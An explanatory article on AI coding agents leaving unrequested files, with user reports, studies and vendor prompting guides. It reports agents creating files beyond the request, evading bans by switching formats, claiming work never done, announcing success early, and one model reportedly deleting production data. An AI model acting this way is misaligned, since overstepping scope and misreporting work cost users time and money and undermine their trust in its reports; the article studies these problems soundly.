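# Unrequested files from AI agents: notes, summaries, helper scripts and documentation nobody asked for

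## What an unrequested artifact is

An unrequested artifact is a file that an AI agent creates and leaves behind when a task ends, although the user did not ask for it, explicitly or implicitly, and the result does not depend on it. An agent here is a language model that works in a loop, using tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands) and a file editor to carry out a task. Agents that can write files often leave more of them than the user wanted. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are the main case, and they mostly leave summaries, notes, test scripts and documentation.

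Suppose a developer maintains a small invoicing program. Invoices dated 31 January and payable in one month show a due date in March instead of 28 February, so she asks an agent to fix the bug. The agent changes two lines of date arithmetic, which corrects the due dates. It also adds SUMMARY.md, a page describing the bug, the fix and the checks it ran; test_fix.py, a script that prints the due dates of a few sample invoices; and a "Date handling" section in the project's README. She can check the two changed lines in a minute, but the additions take longer to check and don't change what the program does.

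The example is invented and fairly mild. The user of the code editor Cursor who started the forum thread *Why Does Claude in Cursor Keep Creating Markdown “Work Summary” Files?* got five documentation files, including a deployment guide, after one change to a notification system.

### How an agent comes to write a file

A language model on its own produces only text. The software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes Claude Code as a harness that supplies the tools and manages what the model sees.

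In the invoicing case, the harness first assembles a text for the model. It contains the system prompt (standing instructions that the harness or product gives before any request), the project's instruction file if there is one (usually CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md), and then the developer's request. The model replies with a tool call, such as a search for "due_date". The harness runs the search and appends the output, and the model continues from the longer text. The model makes more calls to read files, edit them and run the program, until it replies without calling a tool. It makes the fix with one call to the editing tool and creates SUMMARY.md with another, similar call. A user who has switched on automatic acceptance of edits sees no prompt for either.

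All of this text has to fit in the context window, the limited amount a model can work with at one time. When the window fills up, Claude Code compresses the conversation into a summary, and detailed instructions from early on can get lost. A request typed at the start of a long session, such as "no summary files please", may be missing by the end, so Anthropic advises users to put lasting rules in CLAUDE.md instead. A new session starts without the old conversation. Files on disk remain after compression and between sessions, which gives an agent a practical reason to write things down.

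### How training scores an agent's work

Later explanations of the habit lean on three ways of scoring a model's output.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that human raters prefer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. Developers train a model that can follow requests. They collect human preferences between alternative replies and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any reply a score. Then they train the first model to produce replies that score well. The usual way to fit the reward model, which *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also describes, is the Bradley-Terry formula. For a request $x$, a reply $y_c$ that the rater chose and a reply $y_r$ that the rater rejected, it sets

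$$P(y_c \text{ preferred to } y_r) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))}}$$

where $r$ is the score. Equal scores mean a coin flip, and a lead of one point means about a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Nothing in the formula records why the rater preferred a reply. Lambert describes what this stage teaches as largely style, along with preferences that are hard to quantify.

Test-based reward replaces the reward model with a program that runs automatic tests on the code and uses the result as the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026) favours checkable rewards like this wherever a task allows them, because they take few resources to run and return the same score every time, whereas a learned reward model is an approximation with errors that training can exploit. Exploiting those errors to score well without doing what the reward was meant to measure is called reward hacking. For the invoicing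 bug, the test-based reward is the same with or without SUMMARY.md, unless the extra file breaks a test.

The third scorer is an AI judge, a language model that grades another model's work, often against a written list of criteria called a rubric. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluations of coding agents typically combine tests for correctness with a judge for overall quality. Judges can grade open-ended work, but their grades vary from run to run, and developers need to calibrate them against human graders. Unlike a test runner, a judge with access to the files can also raise or lower the grade because of SUMMARY.md.

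### Whom the files are for

The leftovers look alike in a file listing and have quite different readers.

SUMMARY.md is a report to the user, who reads it once, if at all, right after the task. Most of it could have gone in the agent's last chat message.

Plans, progress logs and lists of things tried are notes the agent writes to itself. Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, examined 557 recorded coding sessions and extracted 3,033 occasions on which an agent searched, read, edited or created documentation. They began without a category for agents' working notes but added one while sorting, and it covered 25.1% of the occasions. That share is approximate, because a language model sorted the ambiguous files and no human validated the classification. Agents consulted these notes about as often as they created or edited them (382 times and 367 times).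 Gao and Chen count the notes as documentation because they end up in the repository, where the next person or agent can read them.

Other unrequested artifacts are tools for doing the work: scratch files, helper scripts and tests. A scratch file is a temporary file the agent makes for its own use, and test_fix.py began as one. Such a file doesn't really have a reader, because the agent runs it and looks at the output. Tests are harder to classify, because a good one helps the agent with its current task and also protects the project for years.

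The "Date handling" section is lasting documentation for others, like architecture documents, changelogs and upgrade guides. People read such documentation later, without having seen the conversation.

The blog post *How to stop AI agents from littering your codebase with Markdown files* (2025) lists a sample project's top folder, where several of these kinds have piled up together. Judging by their names, TEST_RESULTS.md is a report, IMPLEMENTATION_PLAN.md is a note and ARCHITECTURE.md is documentation. Each kind needs a different remedy. A report can go in the chat instead, a note can be kept outside the repository, and a scratch file only needs to be deleted. For lasting documentation, someone has to decide whether it belongs in the project.

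### Four questions

Whether a given file counts as an unrequested artifact depends on four questions.

1. Did the user ask for it?
2. Does the task, or the project's custom, imply it?
3. Does the result need it? A quick check is to delete the file and see whether the thing the user asked for still works. A new source file that the fix imports passes easily, even though nobody mentioned it.
4. Is it still there when the agent hands the work back?

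If the answer to any of the first three questions is yes, the file is not an unrequested artifact. The first two questions define the scope of the request, which is what it authorises outright or by implication. A file is an unrequested artifact if it is outside that scope, the result doesn't need it, and it is still there at the end.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of agents overstepping their tasks, uses a very similar rule. Its "File Create" measure flags a run if the agent made an unrequested file that was not in the original repository. It ignores temporary files that the agent removed before finishing and cache files produced by running a program. When the task is to test a function, the agent may also build an isolated test set-up if it needs one. The fourth question follows Anthropic's distinction between the transcript, which is the full record of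 what an agent did, and the outcome, which is the state it left behind. Under this distinction, an agent that deletes all its scratch files has left no artifacts, though it may have wasted effort writing them.

| Item | Asked for? | Implied? | Needed? | Still there? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUMMARY.md | No | No | No | Yes | Unrequested artifact |
| test_fix.py | No | No | No | Yes | Unrequested artifact |
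| "Date handling" in the README | No | No | No | Yes | Unrequested addition to an existing file |
| Regression test, project requires tests | No | Yes | No | Yes | Within scope |
| Migration note, published library | No | Usually | Arguable | Yes | Usually within scope |
| Migration note, private program | No | No | No | Yes | Unrequested artifact |

The README section fits the definition less well, because the README already existed. The same questions work on the added text, but a count of new files will miss it; Do and colleagues measure unrequested changes to existing files separately. Other measures of excess miss far more. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares the length of agents' code changes with that of human fixes, after removing all new files, all non-Python files and all changes to tests. That is reasonable for judging whether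 a fix is too long, but it would also remove all three of the invoicing agent's leftovers, so a low score on that measure is not evidence that an agent left nothing unrequested behind.

The regression test is the first hard case. It fails on the old bug, so it catches the bug if it returns. Suppose the invoicing project's instruction file requires a regression test with every bug fix, and the agent adds one to the existing tests folder. The developer did not ask for it and the due dates are right without it, but the project's custom implies it, so it does not count as unrequested. Such customs are common. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) surveyed 22,854 popular, active repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub and found instruction files in 26.3% of them. Of the repositories with instruction files, an estimated 48.2% had a rule about writing tests.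 That estimate is rough because language models assigned the topics and a human reviewer often disagreed with them.

Custom only authorises certain kinds of test, though. Of the instruction files with rules on test writing, 8.1% forbid trivial tests. A project's habit of adding tests doesn't justify a script in the wrong folder that prints dates and checks nothing. Where there is no instruction file, the project's history can show the custom, for example if the last ten bug fixes each came with a test. In a project with neither rule nor habit, a regression test is strictly an unrequested artifact. Many developers would welcome it anyway, but the four questions only establish whether the request covered the file. Even SUMMARY.md has defenders, and one reply in the Cursor thread suggests letting the agent write such files because they help it remember.

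A migration note is harder to classify. Suppose a developer asks an agent to rename a setting in a library that other people's programs use. This is a breaking change, meaning those programs stop working until their owners adapt them, so the agent adds a note explaining how. The code runs without the note, but the result may still need it if "the result" means a release that people can upgrade to, rather than just the renamed setting. Custom usually settles the question first. Maintainers often ship code and documentation in one pull request, a set of proposed changes that someone reviews before merging. *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark of documentation writing, builds tasks from such pull requests by removing the documentation and giving the agent the code change. It excludes pure refactors, which rearrange code without changing what it does, and cases where the link between the change and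 the need for documentation is unclear. Those exclusions are sensible here too. If the library keeps an upgrade guide, an entry in it is within scope, but a second guide in a new file is not. In a private program with no outside users, the note is out of scope because it has no readers.

### Why a file differs from a long chat reply

SUMMARY.md stays in the project until someone deletes it. If the agent put the whole text in its final message instead, that might be tedious, but the developer could stop reading. The conversation would stay on her own machine, and later sessions wouldn't load it unless she resumed it.

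An unrequested file may also spread to other developers. If someone commits everything in the folder, the file enters version control, the system that records a project's history and shares it among developers, and each colleague then gets a copy. The blog post on littering describes this happening by accident, with the files accumulating over time. If the developer notices the file at once, it is easy to remove, since Claude Code takes snapshots before editing and can undo its own file changes.

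Somebody has to check or delete the file. This is true even of tests, which are meant to save checking. Wang and colleagues point out that when the same agent writes both the code and the tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence, and the user must verify that they capture what was meant. *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?* (2026) links pull requests that are labelled as documentation but also change other files to more work for reviewers and a greater risk of overlooked changes. The invoicing case is the reverse, a code fix with documentation added, but its two changed lines are just as easy to miss among several pages of prose.

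The most serious worry is that someone will later treat the file as authoritative. A colleague who reads the "Date handling" section of the README can't easily tell whether anyone checked it. Rossiello and Subramaniam (2026) argue that too many agents updating too many Markdown files leads to ambiguity, redundancy and "erosion of authoritative truth" for both people and agents.

There is some experimental evidence for agents, but it concerns instruction files. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and the existing code used another. Agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but mostly followed the file anyway. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, studied three outdated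 lines from real projects across 732 runs. Agents still fixed nearly every bug, and the detectable extra work was modest, at about two more tool calls per run for one model and one outdated test command. But the agents never corrected the outdated line, so it would still be there in the next session.

These results do not transfer directly to SUMMARY.md. Xu and Wu attribute their finding to the way the text reaches the model. The harness presents CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md as instructions, while any other file arrives as tool output, which models are trained to give less weight. On that account, a stray summary should carry no more weight than the code beside it. It could still mislead an agent where nothing contradicts it, since agents do act on tool output when no instruction covers the matter, but neither experiment tested this. The concern applies fully when an agent adds unrequested text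 to an instruction file. Among 33,097 agent-written pull requests, Gao and Chen found 692 that changed an AGENTS.md. A stray paragraph there loads as an instruction in every later session, and a count of new files would miss it.

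## What users complain about

From about the end of August to December 2025, users of Cursor complained about unrequested files on the company's support forum, and nearly all of them named one of Anthropic's Claude models. Many of the bug reports include the editor's build date, which gives a rough chronology because a post can't be older than the build it mentions. Each post is one person's account of one project, usually without a log that others could check.

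The earliest complaint is about scripts. In *Why is Claude 4 on Cursor suddenly creating new files for EVERYTHING*, a user with a build from 29 August 2025 wrote that Claude 4 answered any request with a new Python file. When asked to update the documentation, it wrote a Python program to do it. A Cursor staff member couldn't reproduce the problem with the Sonnet 4 models but thought a fault in the model was quite possible. Another developer, who was building a website with Claude Code, found that the agent left temporary scripts throughout the project.

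By October, most complaints were about Markdown (.md) files and Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released at the end of September. In the thread *Sonnet 4.5*, a user who had worked intensively with Sonnet 4.0 reported that it had never produced summary files, but that with the same prompts Sonnet 4.5 produced them every time, once five together. In *Claude 4.5 sonnet keeps writing long .md files*, a user with a build from 10 October also reported getting five files from one request, despite a rule never to create them. The smaller Haiku 4.5 created unrequested files too. In *Claude Haiku 4.5 auto create .md file for small enhance*, a user with a build from 14 October reported getting several for a two-line change.

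The most lopsided case is *Getting insane amount of .md files*, from a user running Sonnet 4.5 on a build from 24 December. The user reports 2,000 lines of Markdown and 400 lines of code in the title, but only 200 lines of code in the body of the post, so the ratio was between five and ten to one.

Rovo Dev, a coding agent from the software company Atlassian, had the same habit as Cursor, according to *Agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 is creating a lot of unnecessary .md* (Rubanskyi, 27 November 2025). Changes totalling about 20 lines sometimes came with two or three new files of more than 60 lines. The files nearly duplicated the plan and closing report that the agent had already printed on the screen.

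Cursor's staff came to agree with the users. They told the Haiku user that Claude creates a lot of extra files in general, and they called this a known issue in two other threads. But the company's email support reportedly told the user with 2,000 lines of Markdown that this was normal and what the user had requested.

### Reports of work that never happened

A worse complaint than clutter is that the agent writes files instead of changing the code. One reply in the Cursor thread about the five notification files, *Why Does Claude in Cursor Keep Creating Markdown “Work Summary” Files?*, says Claude wrote only reports about what it had supposedly done and changed no code. The same user had often seen Haiku 4.5 produce files with names like FINAL_REPORT_SUMMARY.md until someone stopped it manually. The full title of another thread, *Claude Sonnet 4.5 keeps creating useless .md, .sh, .txt or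 test files*, includes the complaint that the agent did so without carrying out the fixes.

These two accounts are brief and include no record of the sessions, but larger samples support the more general point that agents report work they haven't done. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 20,574 real sessions for moments when a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it did. Of the 16,118 episodes it found, 22.6% involved an agent misreporting its own work, typically by announcing success too early, and that share grew over time. *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) cites an analysis of 23,247 agent-written pull requests in which the most common mismatch between description and code was a "phantom change", work that the description claims but that is missing from the code. These findings concern chat messages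 and pull request descriptions, and how often agents put such claims into unrequested files is unknown.

### What the files cost

The most common complaint is about money. Cursor's heavy users pay by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word, and a token of unwanted documentation costs as much as a token of code. The user who started *Claude models WITH CURSOR constantly (& wastefully) generate .md docs files* had accumulated hundreds of Markdown files, none shorter than several hundred lines. The agent updated these files with every later change, which added to the cost each time. It also wrote a README of at least 500 lines for each new database migration (a script that alters a database's structure). The user eventually deleted every documentation file.

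The figures users report are hard to interpret because nobody counted the tokens used for these files separately. This user had used 8.85 billion tokens in a little over 200 days, and the poster with 2,000 lines of Markdown had spent about $2,000 in two weeks, but both totals cover all of their work with Cursor. Another user blamed the files for more than $50 of charges on top of a December subscription, and another said they took up half the context window.

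The other main complaint is lost time. One user complained of waiting ten times longer for something to delete afterwards. That figure is surely an exaggeration, but a model does take a while to write 2,000 lines. Users also have to clean up the files, and the blog post on littering warns about committing them by accident. Users hardly mention the effort of reviewing the files. Those who describe what they do with them mostly delete them, so the kind of review that the invoicing developer should give SUMMARY.md may often not happen.

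### Workarounds

The usual advice is to forbid the files. Cursor's staff suggested a rule, loaded with every request, that bans Markdown summaries and documentation and asks for a brief summary in the chat instead. One user ended the problem with two rules, one against creating documentation, changelog or summary files and the other against providing any summary of the changes.

Several other users reported that the agent ignored their bans, and Cursor's staff conceded that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes does this. In the October thread, a user who had forbidden .md files found the agent writing the same material to .txt files. Another, who wrote that a rule only made the agent create the file and then delete it, still had to pay for the text and wait for it.

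The .txt case suggests that banning a kind of document works better than banning a file extension. Most of the failed bans whose wording users give are about .md files, while the two rules that worked covered documentation and summaries in any format. An agent told not to create .md files can still write its report in another format, which a ban on summary files would also rule out. This is a guess from a handful of anecdotes, and nobody in the threads compared the two wordings on the same task.

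Agents also break rules that have nothing to do with files. Violations of an explicit constraint were the largest category of episode in Tang and colleagues' sessions, at 38.3%. Zarzycki found that 77.8% of projects with instruction files prohibit something, but the census has no figure for bans on summary files.

A designated folder is a gentler remedy. The blog post *How to stop AI agents from littering your codebase with Markdown files* proposes a line in AGENTS.md that sends the agent to a short guide before it creates any documentation. The guide tells the agent to put documents in a docs folder, give them lowercase names that begin with the date, and record who wrote them. The post calls the problem "100% solvable" but reports no test of this method. Even if agents follow the guide, it only organizes the files, which helps a team that wants to keep them but does little for someone paying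 by the token.

Some people switched models because of the files. One user in the notification thread said the files were their main reason for leaving Sonnet 4.5, and Cursor's staff recommended another model for cases where the problem was critical.

### Users who never saw it, or like it

The same user had worked daily with Opus 4.5, Anthropic's larger model, without any rule for or against such files, and had never seen it leave them. Someone who replied to the poster with hundreds of files had never seen the behaviour either, and suspected that an instruction in the poster's configuration was causing it. Several of that poster's colleagues got the files too, and one loved them while another was indifferent.

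The fullest defence of these files comes from a user in the October thread who was building a modular operating system with Claude. The user said that long Markdown files preserve the reasons for a design between sessions and link each bug report to the component it concerns. After weeks away, the user could have the agent read the files to regain context. A developer who works alone defended the practice more mildly, saying that some small files help to track how an application has changed, which larger organisations do with dedicated software.

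This argument for keeping notes is reasonable, but the defender's best example is a single file, PROJECT_JOURNAL.md, which the project keeps on purpose and feeds back to the agent. That file would count as requested under the definition used here. The argument is harder to make for five overlapping descriptions of one notification change. Rubanskyi accepted that such files could help an agent keep track of context, but still found the number excessive.

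### Model, product or the user's own rules

Users disagree about whether the model or the product's system prompt is the cause. Some evidence suggests the model, because people saw the problem in several products. A user in the October thread had noticed it in GitHub Copilot as well as Rovo Dev, and the person who changed from Sonnet 4.0 to 4.5 kept the same prompts. But the poster with hundreds of files insisted that Claude Code, running the same model, did not create unrequested files, and blamed Cursor's system prompt. Rubanskyi suspected Rovo Dev's system prompt. The products also change over time, so someone who switches models over a few weeks may be getting a new system prompt too.

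The two users' accounts of earlier models are also hard to reconcile. One never saw a summary file before Sonnet 4.5. The other had been getting them from Claude since starting with Cursor and remembered a great many from July to September, a period mostly before Sonnet 4.5 came out. Both could be right if the project matters as much as the model. The second user noticed that one repository had far more documentation than the others and couldn't explain why.

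Two users asked the model why it had produced the unrequested files. One answer described a "hardcoded" pattern that complex work must have explanatory documentation, which the user took as a sign of a hidden instruction. The other answer was, in effect, that the user had asked for the reports. Neither answer is evidence of the cause, because a model can produce a plausible reason for its behaviour even if the behaviour had a different cause.

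The users' own rules are the third possible cause, and Cursor's staff asked people to check them. Rubanskyi had no custom rules and the poster with hundreds of files had searched theirs repeatedly, so rules can't explain every case. No one on the forum ran the same task many times while changing one possible cause at a time, which would be needed to separate the three.

### Larger samples

Forum posts can't show how often agents create unrequested files, because people without the problem rarely post about it. Studies of ordinary use avoid that bias, but the available ones measure a broader category than files. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan et al., 2026) used a language model to screen about 43,000 runs of a coding agent at Meta. The model flagged 6.6% for unrequested changes, a category that includes edits to existing files. The rate was 6.55% for Sonnet 4.5 and 5.2% for Opus 4.5. Opus's lower rate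 is consistent with the forum user's preference for it, but the gap is far smaller than the difference between "constantly" and "never".

In the sessions Tang and colleagues studied, agents going beyond the request accounted for 10.2% of episodes, or roughly eight cases per hundred sessions, and that share was falling. Unrequested files are split between two of their categories, since a file counts as a broken constraint if the user had banned it and as overreach if not. Their method depends on the developer objecting in the conversation, so it misses cases where someone deletes SUMMARY.md without comment.

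*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to capturing silent deletions because it compares what agents wrote with what users committed. Only 59.4% of agent-written code survived, and users deleted 29.8%. The deleted code could include many unwanted files, but also features that didn't work, and the breakdown doesn't distinguish them. The developers had all opted in to public logging, so they are probably keener on agents than most.

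*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) compared 567 pull requests made with Claude Code with 567 made by humans. In a labelled sample, 22.1% of the agent-assisted pull requests changed documentation, compared with 14.0% of the human ones, and 39.9% served several purposes at once, compared with 12.2%. The agent-assisted pull requests also had longer descriptions, with a median of 355 words compared with 56, but the median number of files changed was two in both groups.

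Reviewers or authors revised 45.1% of the merged agent-assisted pull requests in one study, and 29.0% of those revisions touched documentation. The study describes agents failing to update documentation to match the code. In its example, a reviewer deleted an outdated section that the agent should have deleted. Reviewers also added tests that agents had left out. The study has no category for unneeded files, and no study found so far counts the ones that reviewers removed.

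Such a count would probably be low anyway. A developer who dislikes summary files can delete them before opening the pull request, so reviewers see only the files that remain. Reviewers also comment little. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Khelifi et al., 2026) found that the median pull request, whether by an agent or a human, had no inline review comments.

### Reports from 2026

The complaints about extra files all concern coding, and none mentions a Claude model newer than the 4.5 generation or any version of Google's Gemini. The lack of complaints is weak evidence about how those models behave, since a behavior can continue after people stop posting about it.

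Two complaints from 2026 about OpenAI's models concern ignored instructions and deleted data rather than extra files. In June, a Codex user wrote in *Codex has recently started ignoring instructions and making unsafe patches* (2026) that GPT-5.4 had become hard to control and that GPT-5.5 followed instructions much better. In July, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) reported that three developers said the model had gone beyond its task and destroyed files or live data they wanted to keep. One of them said the damage began after the requested work was complete.

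An experiment from November 2026 shows that newer Claude models still do unnecessary work, at least on existing code. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) gave agents five already correct pull requests and asked them to review and fix each one, with 25 runs per model. Haiku 4.5 edited the code needlessly in 16 runs and Sonnet 5.5 in all 25. Fable 5.1 did so in 20 and deleted the feature in the other five. The request partly encourages this, since "fix" implies that something is broken. When the agents also had an automatic checker, which found nothing that needed action, they left the code alone in all 75 runs.

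## What model makers' guides and system prompts say

Anthropic and OpenAI publish prompting guides that advise developers how to word instructions for particular models. Many entries describe an unwanted behavior and supply a paragraph that developers can paste into a system prompt to curb it. Such an entry is decent evidence that the company has seen the behavior, because it has little reason to invent faults in its own product. Anthropic's guides for several models since Claude 4 describe extra files or, more broadly, extra work.

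### Anthropic's guides, from Claude 4 to Fable 5.2

In its October 2025 guide for the Claude 4 models, including Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Anthropic wrote that the models sometimes create new files for testing and iteration when they work on code. They use these files, especially Python scripts, as a "temporary scratchpad" before saving their final output, and Anthropic thought this could improve results. For developers who wanted fewer leftover files, it offered a one-sentence instruction to remove temporary files, scripts and helper files at the end of the task.

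That fits the forum complaints about scripts but not the ones about Markdown summaries. In the invoicing case, an agent that followed the clean-up instruction exactly would delete test_fix.py but keep SUMMARY.md, because the summary isn't temporary and doesn't help with iteration.

Elsewhere in the guide, Anthropic described Sonnet 4.5 as more concise than earlier models and liable to skip summaries after using tools, and supplied a prompt for developers who still wanted a quick summary. In a version from before Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had already warned customers that they might have to ask for the "above and beyond" behaviour of older models. Yet Sonnet 4.5 users were getting five summary files from one request. Both accounts could be right if the model wrote less in the chat and more in files, but Anthropic doesn't discuss that possibility.

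Sonnet 4.5 could track how much of its context window remained, a feature Anthropic calls context awareness, and Anthropic suggested a prompt for saving progress before the window filled up. *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's current general guide, says only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 have this feature. Forum users named the same two models in their October complaints about Markdown files. Context awareness might make these models more likely to write notes to files as the window fills up, but the overlap may be a coincidence. No one seems to have tested the connection, and Haiku 4.5 produced an unrequested file after a two-line change, which comes nowhere near filling a context window.

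Anthropic is more direct about the next models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Under the heading "Overeagerness", it writes that they tend to overengineer "by creating extra files", adding unnecessary abstractions and building in flexibility that nobody requested. It suggests limiting changes to those that are "directly requested or clearly necessary", which would exclude SUMMARY.md. The detailed points that follow cover features, code comments, error handling and helper functions, but not separate files.

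A third-party site hosts a copy of Anthropic's instructions for an agent that moves a customer's software to Opus 4.5. The agent should add the remedy only if the user asks for it or reports a problem such as unwanted files. Anthropic apparently saw unrequested files as a nuisance for some customers, which is consistent with one forum user's report of working with Opus 4.5 every day and never seeing a stray summary.

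Anthropic describes Opus 4.8 more favourably. According to its guide *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, the model keeps to the request when its effort setting, which controls how much thinking and work it puts into a task, is low or medium. It also takes prompts literally and doesn't infer requests the user didn't make. But Anthropic recommends a much higher setting, "xhigh", for coding, so a typical coding agent would run at a setting for which Anthropic doesn't describe this restraint.

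The guides for the Claude 5 models also cover unrequested work. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, the model occasionally takes actions nobody asked for, such as drafting an email or creating a backup branch in git, a version control program. Like an unrequested file, a backup branch is something the user has to notice and delete. At higher effort, the model may also tidy or restructure code unrelated to the task.

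Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* says that the reports, Markdown documents and summaries the model writes to disk are often longer than those of earlier models. This finding includes requested documents and doesn't cover how many files the model creates, but an unrequested summary may take longer to check as a result. Opus 5 also verifies its own work without being asked, and it does so excessively if a developer's prompt asks for verification too. Extra test scripts would be a likely result, though Anthropic mentions only wasted tokens.

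Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* covers leftover files in the most detail. When someone asks for an open-ended feature, the model sometimes fixes nearby code, extends behaviour the task didn't mention, or commits more test files than the change warrants. Anthropic suggests an instruction that lets the model check its work by any method but says scratch scripts "need not be kept". Under this instruction, the model should commit tests only if the task asks for them or the repository already keeps tests for that kind of change, at roughly one test per stated behaviour. Anthropic reports that the instruction makes unrequested additions and committed test code "drop substantially" without measurably changing task success, but it publishes no figures.

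It is less clear how the newest models behave. Anthropic's general guide lists "initiative and scope" among the ways Sonnet 5.5 differs from Sonnet 5, a heading that could mean either more initiative or less. The experiment in which Sonnet 5.5 edited already correct code in all 25 runs suggests more, but it didn't test Sonnet 5 for comparison. The differences listed for Fable 5.2 include approvals, code ownership and final reports but not scope, which may only mean that Fable 5.2 behaves like Fable 5.1 in this respect. The general guide still contains the scratchpad passage from 2025, almost word for word, and the passage now refers to "Claude's latest models".

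### The rule Claude Code dropped

Claude Code's system prompt once contained a rule against many of these files: "Don't create planning, decision, or analysis documents unless the user asks for them". The model was to work from the conversation instead of intermediate files. Anthropic has since removed the rule for its more advanced models. Thariq Shihipar, who works at Anthropic, explained why in the company's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026).

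Shihipar mainly argues that a blanket rule is wrong for some requests. When Anthropic first released Claude Code, it wanted strong guidance to prevent the worst outcomes, such as deleted files. But a user may have preferences about documentation, and some very complex code needs a long comment. The rules also clashed. In transcripts of Anthropic's own sessions, a single request could include one instruction to leave documentation "as appropriate" and another not to add comments, and the model had to think harder to reconcile them. Shihipar writes that older models needed the rules anyway, because their comments would often have been incorrect, while newer ones can judge for themselves.

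The old passage covered both code comments and separate documents, but Shihipar's reasons fit the comments much better. He cites no case in which the ban on planning documents did harm. The replacement is a one-sentence instruction to write code that matches the surrounding code in comment density, naming and idiom. A model might infer that a project without summary files doesn't want one, but the instruction doesn't require that inference.

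Anthropic removed the rule as part of a much larger cut, which took out over 80% of the system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5 with "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". This doesn't show whether unrequested files became more common. Shihipar doesn't describe the evaluations, and if they mainly test whether the code works, an extra SUMMARY.md wouldn't change the score. Even with a suitable measure, it would be hard to separate the effect of removing this rule from the effects of the other deletions.

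There may also have been a more general reason. Willison (2026) published an interview with Shihipar and his colleague Cat Wu, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, and his notes include the point that lists of things not to do can lower the quality of the latest models' results. If so, Anthropic might drop even a prohibition that worked, because it made the model's other work worse.

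Yet Anthropic's advice for Fable 5.1 is a long list of things not to do, and Anthropic reports that it works well. The two positions are compatible if the difference is who writes the instruction. Shihipar points out that a general system prompt serves many different requests and can't be as specific as a prompt for one task. A developer who knows that a project doesn't need extra test files can safely forbid them, whereas Anthropic would be guessing what every Claude Code user needs.

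The old rule in Claude Code's system prompt might also explain why one forum user got unrequested files from Cursor but not from Claude Code. The rule covered documents but not scripts, which is consistent with another developer finding temporary scripts all over a project after using Claude Code. But Shihipar doesn't say when Anthropic added the rule, so it may not have been in place when these people posted.

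### Where the guides ask for more files

For long tasks, Anthropic recommends creating the same kinds of file that users complain about. *Prompting best practices* suggests using the first context window to write tests and a setup script such as init.sh. The agent keeps the status of each test in tests.json and its notes in progress.txt. A later session begins by reading both files and the git log. Anthropic's sample progress.txt has only a few lines, which cover two completed changes, the failing test to look at next and a reminder not to remove tests.

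Anthropic gives similar advice in its Fable 5 guide, writing that the model performs particularly well when it can record lessons from earlier runs, and suggesting a place for it to keep notes, which can be as simple as a Markdown file. But Anthropic also says the model shouldn't save what the repository or chat history already records, should update an existing note instead of creating a duplicate, and should delete notes that turn out to be wrong. SUMMARY.md would break the first rule, since the code change and the agent's closing message already contain most of it, and so would most of the five overlapping files about one notification change.

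Files like progress.txt aren't unrequested artifacts when a developer's instructions call for them. Problems arise when someone writes standing instructions for week-long projects and then asks for a two-line fix. Suppose the invoicing developer has pasted in both Anthropic's clean-up instruction and its reminder that it is "unacceptable to remove or edit tests". The agent has just written test_fix.py, which prints some dates and checks nothing. Under these instructions, the agent should delete the file if it is a temporary script but must keep it if it is a test. A cautious agent would probably keep it, since deleting an extra file later is easier than restoring a missing test.

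Some of the sample prompts encourage extra work in general. To get a better analytics dashboard, Anthropic suggests asking for as many relevant features as possible and telling the model to "go beyond the basics". That is reasonable for someone who wants a showpiece. Anthropic assumes that current models do what the prompt specifies and need to be told when to do more, which is hard to reconcile with the entry on overeagerness further down the same page. The assumption may be true of features but not of files, or it may describe models newer than Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

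The guides don't discuss training, so none of this shows that Anthropic trained its models to write progress files. A company might well train models on the workflows it recommends, and the habit could then carry over to small tasks where such files aren't useful.

### OpenAI's guides and the norms on scope

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* includes sample prompts meant to address behaviour that OpenAI has seen in GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The coding prompt tells the model not to add tests unless the user requests them, the repository requires them, or they would catch a specific regression that existing tests would miss. It also discourages unnecessary helper and utility functions. There is no mention of stray Markdown files, which fits with the forum complaints being almost entirely about Claude.

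OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules on tests differ on the hard case in the invoicing example, where an agent adds a regression test to a project that has neither a rule nor a habit of adding them. OpenAI's third condition would allow the test if no existing test covers the bug. Anthropic's instruction for Fable 5.1 would not, because nobody asked for the test and the repository doesn't keep tests of that kind. Both rules are defensible, but an evaluation that counts unrequested files would penalise an agent for following OpenAI's advice.

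OpenAI seems more worried about Astra doing too little. When a request is ambiguous, Astra may suggest what to do and wait for the user's approval, so OpenAI supplies prompts that instruct it to have a "bias towards action" and keep working until the task is complete. The prompts limit this to steps within the scope of the task. OpenAI has also moved towards shorter instructions, as Anthropic did with Claude Code. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, short prompts that describe the desired outcome usually work better than long ones that prescribe a process.

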